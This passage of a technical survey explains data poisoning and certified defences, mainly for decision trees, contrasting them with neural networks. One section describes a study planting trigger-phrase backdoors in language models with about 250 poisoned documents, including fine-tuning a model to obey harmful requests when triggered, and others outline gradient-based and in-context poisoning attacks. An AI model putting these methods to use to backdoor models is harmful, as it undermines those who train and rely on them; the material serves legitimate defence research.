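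| Input | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | white | white | black |
| B | black | white | white |
| C | white | black | white |

Every vote is two to one, so no input can be certified on its own. But an attacker who controls one tree can reverse at most two of the three predictions: A and C with tree 1, A and B with tree 2, or B and C with tree 3.

Chen and colleagues calculate such collective certificates with an integer program that searches for the set of affected models that reverses the most predictions. On the bank marketing data with a budget of one, individual certificates left 401 of 10,000 predictions unprotected, but under the collective certificate an attacker could reverse at most 282 at once. As the budget grew, the collective certificate covered a smaller share of the predictions that individual certificates left unprotected. With a budget of five, the number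 of guaranteed predictions rose only from 4,686 to 4,930.

The problem is NP-hard. For larger tasks, Chen and colleagues divide the test set into groups, solve each group separately and add up the results. This lets the attacker use a different attack on each group, so the guarantee remains valid but may be smaller than the true number.

A collective certificate is useful to an organisation that wants to guarantee a minimum accuracy. It does not identify which predictions will survive, so a loan applicant cannot use it to check whether their own decision is safe.

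### Tests with trees as members

In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti and colleagues divided training sets among 3 to 21 random forests and combined their predictions by vote. They flipped 10% to 35% of the labels at random and averaged the results of five runs. The next table gives the accuracy in percent with no labels flipped, with 10% flipped, and with 35% flipped.

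| Dataset | Training elements | One forest | 3 forests | 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 1,628 | 91.9 / 88.4 / 69.5 | 91.1 / 89.6 / 75.7 | 88.2 / 89.0 / 81.4 |
| Android malware | 11,607 | 98.8 / 96.5 / 76.3 | 98.5 / 98.1 / 84.0 | 97.1 / 97.2 / 96.2 |
| Spambase | 2,901 | 94.9 / 91.7 / 77.5 | 93.4 / 93.1 / 83.8 | 90.1 / 90.5 / 90.2 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 864 | 69.9 / 68.1 / 52.3 | 68.8 / 68.5 / 58.6 | 67.6 / 66.2 / 58.3 |

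Anisetti and colleagues emphasise the protection against heavy poisoning, which is impressive on the malware data. At 10% poisoning, already a high budget for a real attacker, three forests were better than one on all four datasets, but 21 forests were worse than one on two of them. On those two, dividing the data among 21 forests lowered accuracy more than the added protection raised it.

The vote-counting argument does not explain these results, because random flips give every forest about the same share of wrong labels, so there is no majority of clean forests to outvote the rest. The forests probably make different mistakes because their wrong labels are in different places, and these mistakes partly cancel out in the vote. An attacker who chooses the flips can prevent this. When Calzavara and colleagues chose the flips with Timber, bagging recovered only part of the loss on most datasets.

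Anisetti and colleagues measured accuracy but did not calculate certificates. With 21 forests, counting votes could certify robustness to at most 10 label flips, or 0.6% of the Musk2 training set. It would not cover insertions or deletions, because after hashing, the procedure deals out the elements of each hash group to the forests in turn, and one inserted element can shift all the later ones in its group to other forests. A label flip does not change the order, since the hash uses only the features. Omitting the dealing step would restore the guarantee for insertions and deletions, but would make the parts less equal in size.

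The same paper tested three random changes to features, such as setting values to zero. The changes lowered a single forest's accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, so voting could recover little accuracy.

Tree ensembles also appear in certified methods for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022), Hammoudeh and Lowd show how to turn a regression problem into a vote. Suppose that 25 models estimate the loss on a loan and the final prediction is their median. If 21 of the estimates are at most 100, an attacker must push nine of them above 100 to move the median above 100. Treating "at most 100" and "above 100" as two classes gives the same result, since a 21-to-4 majority withstands eight changed votes.

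*Feature partition aggregation*, the method in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023), divides the features, rather than the training elements, among the models. If each model uses only its own features, an attacker who alters one feature can influence only one model, even by altering that feature in every training element and in the test input. The guarantee therefore holds for a bounded number of altered features, which suits an attacker who controls a single sensor or data source. The paper's regression experiments use ensembles of LightGBM models.

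### What the guarantee costs

Splitting the data into more parts gives more votes, which allows larger certificates, but each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off with neural networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). In the next table, the median certificate is the number of insertions and deletions for which half of all test images were still correctly classified and certified.

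| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, the vote is still accurate when each model is right only half the time, because the models' errors are spread over nine wrong digits. On the other two datasets, splitting the data into more parts reduced both accuracy and the median certificate. With 100 parts, each traffic-sign model is trained on about nine images per class.

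If each tree needs s elements to be useful, a training set T supports at most |T|/s trees, so even a unanimous vote withstands at most |T|/(2s) changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures an upper limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of this limit when its members use the most data-efficient learning algorithm.

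Splitting the data reduces accuracy most for small groups, though overall accuracy may hardly change. If 150 of 10,000 elements come from a minority, each of 50 trees is trained on about three of them, too few to learn a pattern that applies only to that minority.

The ones and sevens allow a rough comparison with Antidote, which certified 38 of 100 test images for up to 64 inserted elements in a depth-2 tree. With 130 parts of about 100 images each, certifying a prediction against 64 insertions would require a vote of at least 129 to 1. With 400 parts of about 32 images each, a vote of 264 to 136 would be enough. Trees trained on 32 images might well agree that often on such an easy task, but neither Drews and colleagues nor Levine and Feizi tested this. Once the trees are trained, certifying a prediction takes only as long as collecting their votes, which is far less time than an Antidote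 proof takes.

Vote counting works with trees of any depth, and each member can be a random forest or a boosted ensemble, which Antidote cannot analyse. A part with 32 elements is too small to support a very deep tree, so this flexibility matters mainly for large datasets. Vote counting is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one change gives the attacker complete control of a model. For label flips, the 2026 exact certification method mentioned earlier analyses such ensembles more precisely.

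The defender also gives up a model that people can read. A bank can explain a single tree's decision with one trace, such as an income above one threshold and a debt below another. With 50 trees, each trained on 2% of the data, there are 50 traces, which may test different features. A bank that has already made decisions with a single tree cannot use a vote to certify them, so it still needs a proof about the original learner.

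## How much corruption tree learning tolerates on average

A certificate covers one input, but a bank or mail provider may care more about the error rate, which is the probability that the trained tree misclassifies a new item from the same source as the training data. Learning theorists have studied since the 1980s how low this rate can stay when a fraction η of the training set T is corrupt. A budget of n changes corresponds to η = n/|T|.

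### Random, malicious and nasty noise

Under random label noise, each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Angluin and Laird introduced this model for unintentional errors. *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains that η must stay below ½ because a label that is wrong half the time carries no information. With 10,000 elements and η = 1%, about 100 labels are wrong, and almost never more than 150. This resembles a label-flip budget, except that the flipped labels are random.

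Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study a stronger model that goes back to Valiant. Each time the learner draws an element, an adversary replaces it with probability η and may choose any features and any label for the replacement. The adversary knows the correct classifier, the data distribution and the learning algorithm's internal state, but cannot choose which elements to replace.

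Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz removed this restriction in 2002. In their model, nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole training set and then chooses which fraction η of it to replace. This is the replacement budget defined earlier. In the example with 13 elements, the white elements at 7, 8, 9 and 10 keep the root split where it is. A nasty adversary with four changes can remove exactly these, while a malicious one who happens to get four replacements will almost always miss at least one of them.

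### A limit for every learning algorithm

Random label noise is the mildest of the three. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy despite it, as long as η stays a fixed distance below ½. With malicious or nasty noise, the error cannot fall much below η, however much data the learner has.

Kearns and Li's limit makes this precise for malicious noise. If

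η ≥ ε/(1 + ε),

no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε. For ε = 5%, the limit on η is about 4.8%.

To see why, suppose two possible rules for which borrowers repay disagree only about a group making up a share ε of applicants. The adversary uses every element they control to show a member of this group with the wrong label. Each element in the training data is then a correctly labeled member of the group with probability (1 − η)ε and a wrongly labeled one with probability η. These probabilities are equal at η = ε/(1 + ε), so the data look the same whichever rule is correct. A learner that picks the wrong rule misclassifies the whole group, giving an error of ε.

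A nasty adversary needs only about half as much corruption, because relabelling half of the group has the same effect. A learner may do better by tossing a coin to label each member of the disputed group, since it then gets only half of them wrong. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999) gives the limit for such randomised predictions as 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 9.1% for ε = 5%.

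Learning close to the limit also takes far more data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that it requires at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ elements, where Δ is the distance between η and ε/(1 + ε), and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the permitted models can label in every possible way. For ε = 5%, raising η from 4% to 4.7% multiplies the first term by about 150.

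### Random label errors and the best split

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, show that random label noise leaves the choice of split unchanged if the sample is large enough. If a node has a share p of white elements, the expected share after the noise is

(1 − 2η)p + η.

The noise moves the class proportions in every node towards an even mix by the same factor. This multiplies the Gini impurity reduction of every split by (1 − 2η)², so the ranking of the splits stays the same.

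In the example, x ≤ 10 reduces the impurity score by 3.35 and x ≤ 11 by 2.26. In a large sample with the same proportions and 10% wrong labels, both reductions shrink to 64% of their original values, so x ≤ 10 still gives the larger reduction. The majority label in each leaf also stays the same, because the difference between the two label shares is multiplied by 1 − 2η and keeps its sign.

The sample must be large because these are averages. Suppose η = 20% and the split stays in place. In the left leaf, which has seven white elements and two black ones, random flips reverse the majority with a probability of about 11%. With 700 white and 200 black elements, a reversal is practically impossible. Heavier noise requires larger nodes, since at η = 40% the impurity reductions shrink to 4% of their original size and chance fluctuations can hide the differences between them. The result is therefore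 weakest near the bottom of a deep tree, where nodes are small.

Entropy doesn't have this property in general. Ghosh and colleagues give an example with two candidate splits:

| | Left side: share of elements, positive labels | Right side: share of elements, positive labels | Entropy gain without noise | Entropy gain with η = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 50%, 10% positive | 50%, 50% positive | 0.147 | **0.0047** |
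| Split B | 30%, 1% positive | 70%, 42% positive | **0.169** | 0.0042 |

Split B scores well on entropy because its left side is almost pure, but the noise raises the share of positives there from 1% to about 40%. Split A scores better on Gini impurity with or without the noise. Ghosh and colleagues consider the example unusual because entropy nearly always gave the same split with and without noise in their simulations. The trees and random forests they trained on noisy labels were about as accurate as those trained on clean ones.

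The argument relies on every label having the same chance of being wrong. Suppose 30% of white labels turn black and no black label changes. Gini still ranks the splits in the same order, because the impurity reduction depends on the difference between the white shares on the two sides, and this difference shrinks by the same factor for every split. But a leaf that is 60% white now appears 42% white and predicts black.

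### A guarantee for greedy trees under nasty noise

Blanc and colleagues prove a guarantee against adversarial changes to features and labels. It applies to ID3, C4.5, CART and other learners that choose splits by impurity, and depends on how informative the available splits are. This is measured by the share of all black elements that a split sends right minus the share of all white elements that it sends right. At the root of the example tree, x ≤ 10 sends four of the six black elements right and none of the white ones, a difference of 0.67. The guarantee requires a number γ such that, on the clean data, every node the learner could create has a split with a difference of at least γ in either direction.

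(On data with equally common classes, such a split predicts the label correctly with a probability of ½ + γ/2. Blanc and colleagues write ½ + γ, which doesn't match their definition, but the factor of two makes no difference to the form of the result.)

The theorem states that if

η ≤ O(εγ),

a tree with exp(O(1/(γ²ε²))) leaves has an error of at most ε, with high probability over the draw of the sample. The notation O(…) means "up to a constant factor", and the theorem doesn't specify the constants.

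The proof treats tree learning as boosting in the original sense of combining many weak guesses into an accurate prediction. Each split is a weak guess, slightly better than chance. Kearns and Mansour analysed trees this way in 1996 for data without noise. The proof has three steps.

- *Clean data offer progress.* The impurity reduction of a split is at least 16 times the square of the covariance between the split and the label (with Gini impurity scaled as 4p(1 − p)). This covariance is the difference defined above times the white share times the black share. Any leaf with mixed labels therefore has a split that helps.
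- *Corruption hides little of it on average.* If a fraction η′ of a leaf is corrupt, the covariance of the good split still reaches γ times the product of the two shares in the corrupted leaf, minus at most 3η′. An adversary can concentrate their changes on one leaf and hide every good split there, but the average of η′ over all leaves, weighted by size, is at most 2η.
- *Progress cannot go on for ever.* As long as the error on the corrupted data is at least 12η/γ + ε, the average reduction available in the leaves is at least 4γ²ε². With s leaves, one of them must offer at least 4γ²ε²/s of the tree's total impurity, and the greedy learner takes the best offer. After t splits, the reductions add up to at least 4γ²ε² · ln t. Since the impurity starts at no more than 1, the error must fall below 12η/γ + ε by the time t reaches exp(1/(4γ²ε²)).

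The error on clean data can be higher by at most η. For a target of 10% and γ = 0.2, εγ suggests a tolerable corruption of 2%, or 200 of 10,000 elements. But the true figure could be much larger or smaller because the constant is unspecified. The last two columns of the next table use the constants from the proof, with half of the 10% reserved for the effects of corruption.

| γ | εγ | Corruption covered by the proof | Leaves that are certainly enough |
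|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.04% | about 10⁴³⁴³ |
| 0.2 | 2% | 0.08% | about 10¹⁰⁸⁶ |
| 0.6 | 6% | 0.24% | about 10¹²¹ |

No training set could be large enough for such trees, and the required sample grows with the size of the tree. Real trees reach a low error with far fewer leaves, so the theorem helps explain how tolerance depends on ε and γ but can't serve as a certificate for a particular dataset. The heavy losses that Timber caused by flipping 10% of the labels don't contradict the theorem, since that much corruption is well outside the range it covers.

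The analysed learner differs slightly from common software in that it always splits the leaf with the largest reduction anywhere in the tree and stops at a chosen number of leaves. A maximum depth of 1 or 2, as in most of the certification experiments, would stop the learner long before the guarantee applies. Blanc and colleagues leave random forests and XGBoost to future work.

In one case, the size of the tree gives a lower bound on γ. Suppose the features are binary and independent, the correct classifier is a tree with s leaves, and raising a feature never changes the correct label from positive to negative. Then γ is at least 1/log s. With logarithms to base 2, this bound is 0.25 for a tree with 16 leaves.

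### Corruption that hides every useful split

The dependence on γ is close to the best possible for greedy learners. Blanc and colleagues construct data on which corruption of order εγ · log(1/ε) can prevent the learner from reaching error ε unless the tree's size is exponential in the number of features.

To see how the attack works in a simpler case, suppose the label is the majority of 101 yes/no features, and many other features are unrelated to it. Each of the 101 agrees with the label in about 54% of elements, so splitting on any of them helps slightly. The adversary replaces 7.4% of the training set with elements in which all 101 features contradict the label. Each feature then agrees with the label exactly half the time, and no split reduces the impurity. An ordinary learner stops at the root and misclassifies half of all inputs. A learner that keeps splitting has no basis for choosing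 the relevant features over the irrelevant ones.

The attack works because a greedy learner examines one feature at a time. A method that considered the features together could easily spot the planted elements, because honest data would almost never contain an element in which all 101 features contradict the label. Blanc and colleagues ask whether a modified tree learner could avoid the lower bound. Kearns and Li's more general limit would permit this, since it allows corruption close to ε, while greedy learners can be relied on to tolerate only about γε.

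### Low average error with fragile predictions

These theorems bound only the error, so they are consistent with the instability of single trees described earlier. The tree can change completely as long as the inputs it misclassifies remain rare.

Suppose a tree has 100 leaves with 100 training examples each, all the labels within each leaf agree, and flipping labels doesn't change the splits. An attacker who can flip 51 labels, about 0.5% of the training set, can reverse the prediction of one leaf. If each leaf receives 1% of future inputs, the error rises by only one percentage point, but no individual prediction is safe because the attacker can choose any leaf.

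### When the attacker knows the input

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, extend learning theory to an attacker who sees the training set, the input and its correct label before choosing up to n changes to the training set. The targeted error is the probability that some permitted change leads to a wrong prediction for a random input. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, relate this error to pointwise robustness. The targeted error is at least the larger of the ordinary error and the share of inputs that are not robust, and at most their sum. If a tree misclassifies 10% of inputs and 20% are not robust, the targeted error is between 20% and 30%.

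The targeted error can be 100% after a single training-set change if the tree is grown until every leaf is pure. The attacker inserts an element with the same features as the targeted input and the wrong label. The input then lands in the same leaf as this element, and the leaf predicts the wrong label, unless the training set already contained an element with identical features. Limiting the depth or requiring a minimum number of elements per leaf means the attacker has to make more changes.

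Other ways of using the same data do much better. Gao and colleagues prove that if some model in a class classifies everything correctly and the class is learnable without an attacker, it remains learnable with one, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the training set. Their method, like those already described, takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. With a million elements and a budget of 1,000, the proof would use about 32,000 parts of 32 elements each, and the attacker could reach about 3% of the parts.

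A defender who needs a single tree rather than such a vote can train it on a secret random sample of about 32 elements, which has at most a 3% chance of containing an altered element. This works only if the attacker cannot predict the sample. It also gives no certificate and discards nearly all the data.

Gao and colleagues show that an attacker who controls any fixed fraction of the data, however small, can push the targeted error of linear classifiers toward 100% by flipping labels alone. The argument also applies to trees with one feature and three leaves. Suppose all correct labels are white. The attacker chooses a short interval that contains the input at a random position, and flips every label in it. The data now look exactly like clean data from a source where that interval is black. A learner that becomes perfectly accurate on clean data as the sample grows must learn that the interval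 is black, so it predicts black for the input.

Hanneke and colleagues avoid this by giving up perfect accuracy on clean data. Their vote uses parts of roughly 1/(7η) elements, or about 14 for η = 1%, and the parts stay that small however large the training set becomes. No member of the vote can learn very fine detail, so a false pattern in a short interval has little influence. The targeted error is then at most of the order of dη, where d is again the VC dimension, and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. (The proved lower bound stops at an error of 1%, so it doesn't rule out better results where dη is large.)

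For trees with up to L leaves, d is at least L, because such a tree can assign any combination of labels to any L points with different values of a feature. The 100-leaf example shows why the product appears. If an attacker concentrates a fraction η of the whole training set on one of L equal leaves, they control a fraction Lη of that leaf. The greater flexibility of deeper trees therefore comes with a higher targeted error.

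Noisy data make any learner without randomness, including ordinary CART, more vulnerable to poisoning. Suppose a leaf holds 10,000 elements whose labels are fair coin flips, so no prediction can be right more than half the time. In about 95% of samples, the number of white labels is within 100 of 5,000. An attacker who can flip 101 labels can then make whichever label is wrong for the input the majority, which raises the error from 50% to at least 95%.

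Randomizing the prediction prevents this. Suppose the leaf always predicts black when at most 40% of its labels are white, always predicts white when at least 60% are, and in between predicts white with a probability that rises steadily. Flipping 1% of the labels then shifts the probability by only five percentage points, so the error rises to about 55%. However, the leaf makes some unnecessary errors when one class has a slight majority.

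In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove that randomised learners can keep the additional error to about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can guarantee less. The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers in advance. More data doesn't remove this error if η stays fixed, because for every learner there is a single distribution on which the attacker can force it at infinitely many sample sizes.

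## Why poisoning a tree differs from poisoning a neural network

Limits such as Kearns and Li's hold for every learning algorithm, but an attacker's method for finding harmful changes and a defender's method for ruling them out depend on how the particular algorithm learns.

A neural network predicts by multiplying and combining the features using a large set of numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and uses gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of training elements, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on that batch, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A tree learner counts labels and chooses one split after another, with no weights to adjust.

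### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

An attacker who inserts a set P of elements into a training set T wants the trained model to do badly on a set V of clean inputs. Written as an optimisation problem, this has two levels:

maximise L(V, ŵ) over all permitted P,

where ŵ are the weights that minimise the training error on T ∪ P.

The inner level is ordinary training, and the outer level is the attacker's search. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that different choices of L give targeted and backdoor attacks. The search is difficult because testing a single choice of P requires a complete training run.

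Gradients make this search much shorter. Suppose a model has one weight w, starts at w = 0 and outputs w · x. Its only training element has x = 2 and a target value of 1. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent gives w = 0.2 · x = 0.4. The attacker can see from this formula that raising x by 0.1 would raise the weight by 0.02, and the output for an input of 5 by 0.1. They can therefore tell which way to move the element, and roughly how far, without training again. With many steps and many weights, the chain rule gives the same information.

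Early attacks calculated this gradient at the end point of training, which they had to reach almost exactly. They also had to solve a system of equations, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of weights. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) removed both requirements. Its method stops training after a fixed number of steps, then runs the steps in reverse and adds up the influence of the poisoned element along the way. It recalculates the earlier weights instead of storing them.

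In small-scale tests of the attack, with 100 training emails and an attacker who controlled 15% of the data, the error of two linear spam classifiers rose to as much as 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden neurons to 25%. On handwritten digits, poisoning less than 6% of the data almost doubled the error of logistic regression and raised it far more than random label flips did.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes later attacks that work on realistic networks. MetaPoison optimises all the poisoned images together, using several networks at different stages of training. Witches' Brew alters training images so that their gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would make the network misclassify the target. Ordinary training on these images then moves the weights towards that misclassification.

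### Why a tree offers no gradient to follow

Suppose an attacker inserts one black element into the 13-element dataset at a position v of their choice. The depth-1 tree classifies an input of 5 as white for every value of v, so the gradient of this prediction with respect to v is zero everywhere. If v lies between 10 and 11, the midpoint threshold moves smoothly with v, but this affects only inputs between 10 and 11.

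As a training element moves, a tree's error on a fixed set of inputs generally stays constant, then jumps when the learner chooses a different split or a threshold passes one of the inputs. The gradient is zero on the flat stretches and undefined at the jumps. Calzavara and colleagues conclude that the usual two-level formulation doesn't work for trees.

The scores behind the splits do change gradually. In the earlier example with four deletions, the root split's lead over its rival shrank with each deletion, although the prediction changed only after the fourth. An attacker could track this lead instead of the prediction. But they would first have to choose which of the many rival splits to promote, and in a deeper tree the candidate splits further down change whenever a split above them does. Greedy search avoids the problem by retraining after each change.

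The attacker can also use a substitute network's gradients to optimise the poison, as CatBack does against XGBoost. How well this works depends on the two models involved. Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poisons designed on one linear classifier worked about as well on another, but those designed on the small network did much less damage to the linear classifiers.

### What a single element changes

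In a batch of 20, each training example contributes a twentieth of the average gradient and can shift every weight in the network. The next batch starts from slightly different weights, so the example's effect continues through the rest of training. If the final shift is small, the network's outputs change only slightly, and predicted labels change only for inputs that were already close to a decision boundary.

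A decision tree responds abruptly to changes in its training set. Altering one training example usually leaves every split unchanged, but if it leads the learning algorithm to choose a different split, predictions can change even for inputs far from that example.

A defender therefore has to look for different warning signs in a tree. A network's output gives some indication of how large a shift would reverse the label, but a tree's vote count does not show how close other splits came to being chosen.

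### Correctly labelled poisons near a target

The inner layers of a neural network turn the original features into new ones, called a representation, which the last layer uses to classify the input. Two images that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same representation.

Feature collision attacks exploit this. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a particular photo of a dog, t, as a cat. They start with an ordinary photo of a cat, b, and look for an altered photo x that minimises

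‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f gives the representation and β sets the balance between the two goals. The first term pulls the photo's representation towards that of the dog. The second keeps the pixels close to the original, so anyone who labels the photo will still correctly call it a cat. A network that trains on enough such photos learns to treat the area around f(t) as cats, and misclassifies the dog.

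According to Goldblum and colleagues, this works best when the victim takes a publicly available network and retrains only its last layer, because the attacker then knows f. Later versions surround the target with several poisons instead of placing them all on top of it. The attacks remain brittle when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture and training settings.

An ordinary decision tree tests the original features, so it lacks the hidden representation that lets an attacker of a neural network move a picture of a cat next to one of a dog. A poisoned element affects the vote in the target's leaf only if it gets the same results as the target on the tests leading there. The two can still differ widely in other ways, because a tree may test only a few features. If a bank's tree uses only income and debt, the record of any real defaulter with the same income and debt as the target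 counts against the target. The attacker has to find or create such a record and cannot produce it by making invisible changes to an unrelated one.

The protection disappears if an organisation first runs its images or texts through a network and trains the tree on the resulting representations. The tree then tests those representations, so an element that collides with the target is likely to end up in the same leaf.

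### Proofs about counts and proofs about weights

Tree learning is also easier to describe in a proof than neural network training. Splits depend only on label counts, so Antidote can work with ranges of counts. It needs only one round of analysis per level of the tree. The order of the training elements does not matter, and a single tree has no random starting point.

A proof about a network has to follow the weights through every training step. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* builds on two earlier methods, Abstract Gradient Training and MIBP-CERT, which calculate a range after each step that contains every weight value the attacker could have caused. These ranges tend to widen. Suppose a weight lies between 0 and 1, and a training step halves it by subtracting half its value. The result lies between 0 and 0.5, but simple interval arithmetic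 subtracts [0, 0.5] from [0, 1] and gives [−0.5, 1]. After ten such steps, the calculated range is about 58 wide, and the true range is about 0.001. Practical methods use tighter calculations but still accumulate this kind of error.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* avoids the ranges by writing the complete training run as a set of constraints for a solver:

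- A yes/no variable for each training element records whether the attacker changed it, and the sum of these variables may not exceed the budget n.
- Further variables represent the weights after each step. Constraints tie each set of weights to the previous one through the gradient.
- Each hidden neuron needs a yes/no variable for every element and step, because it is either active or switched off.
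- One more yes/no variable per test input represents the final prediction.

The constraints are quadratic because they multiply unknown weights by unknown features. Any solution that satisfies them is a working attack, and the solver's bound on the best possible solution is a certificate. If the best attack found matches the bound, the answer is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the bound is still valid but may be too pessimistic.

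The formulation covers networks with several layers, but all the experiments use a single linear layer, which amounts to a linear classifier or linear regression. This is probably because hidden layers add so many variables. In one test, where the model was trained for four passes over 80 flowers from the Iris dataset, a hidden layer of 100 neurons would have added 32,000 yes/no variables. Even without hidden layers, on an artificial dataset with 100 training elements and nine features, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour only for up to five label flips. The earlier range-based methods certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting tested, which the paper attributes to the datasets being smaller than those previously used with these methods.

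The certificates also depend on a fixed starting point and a fixed order of the training data, with each poisoned element in the same position as the one it replaces. A defender would have to record the random seed and could not apply the certificate to a model trained with a different seed. Antidote's certificates for a single tree don't have these conditions, although its proofs are incomplete.

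### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The poisoning budget for a decision tree is usually given as a percentage of the training set. A percentage can be misleading for large language models, which learn from web text that almost anyone can write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether larger models take more samples to poison.

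They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Larger models were trained on more text, from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. They trained 72 models in all, with three random seeds per setting and some extra runs on half or double the usual amount of text.

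With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues tested only three poisoned-document counts, so the minimum needed could still vary between model sizes. However, the backdoors also emerged at similar points during training, especially with 500 documents.

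Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained the finished model further) to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success rate. In another test, the attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. A single tree has no comparable requirement, because it comes out the same whatever order the elements arrive in.

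Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally do before releasing a model. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made their model switch from English to German.

The gap between these 250 documents and the 10% of labels that Timber flips does not mean that language models are thousands of times easier to poison. Timber has to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, where correct labels counteract the flipped ones. The attack on the language model only has to make it react to a trigger phrase that presumably almost never appears in clean text. A document of 1,680 tokens is also a different unit from one label in a table.

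Backdoors in trees are a closer comparison, and a constant number of poisoned elements can be enough there too. Adding one white element at 20 planted a backdoor in the fully grown tree for the 13 elements. One would still be enough if every original element occurred 100 times, because no clean data lie in that region. The same duplication would raise the number of deletions needed to change the depth-1 prediction for an input of 5 from four to 340. Whether an attacker needs more changes as the dataset grows therefore depends partly, in both trees and networks, on how much clean data the poison has to outweigh.

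### One copied row, tested on five models

The most direct comparison of trees and networks under the same small budget comes from a study of tabular foundation models. These pretrained networks take a new table's labelled rows as context and predict the label of a further row in a single pass, without training on the table. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) poisoned this context for two such models, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5, and trained a random forest, CatBoost and a logistic regression on the same poisoned rows.

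The attacker knows the target row, whose prediction they want to change. They overwrite one to five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of it that carry the wrong label. Alparslan used 30 datasets with two classes, numerical features and at most 2,400 context rows each. Five copies never made up more than 1.2% of the context. He selected 1,480 target rows and counted an attack only if the model had classified the row correctly beforehand. The table shows the percentage of these predictions that changed, averaged over the datasets.

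| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 53 | 79 | 94 | 97 | 99 |
| TabPFN | 65 | 90 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Random forest | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| CatBoost | 52 | 80 | 93 | 97 | 99 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

As a control, Alparslan inserted the same copies with the correct label. This changed only one correct prediction across all models and budgets, so the wrong label caused the effect. The attack was also hard to notice, since the two foundation models predicted other rows almost as well as before.

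The random forest's result is expected because its 100 trees kept splitting until every leaf was pure. One mislabelled copy of the target row is enough to change such a tree's prediction, and most of the trees' samples contain the copy. All 16 predictions that withstood a single copy were for target rows with a genuine duplicate in the data. No method could certify the other predictions against even one replacement.

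CatBoost limits its trees to six levels, so a copy usually shares its leaf with other rows. In the logistic regression, which fits one set of weights to all the rows, a single copy typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.003. But the logistic regression was also the least accurate of the five models on clean data.

How strongly a model relies on the rows most similar to the input seems to matter more than whether it uses trees or a neural network. The foundation models are networks, yet a single copy changed most of their predictions, about as often as it did for CatBoost.

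TabPFN, a foundation model, predicts by weighting each context row and summing the weights for each label. In the predictions that changed after one copy was added, the copy received 31% of the total weight on average, too little to decide the prediction alone. But it also raised the combined weight of the genuine rows with the wrong label from 11% to 45%. In a leaf of a decision tree, a copy adds one vote and cannot increase the weight of the other votes.

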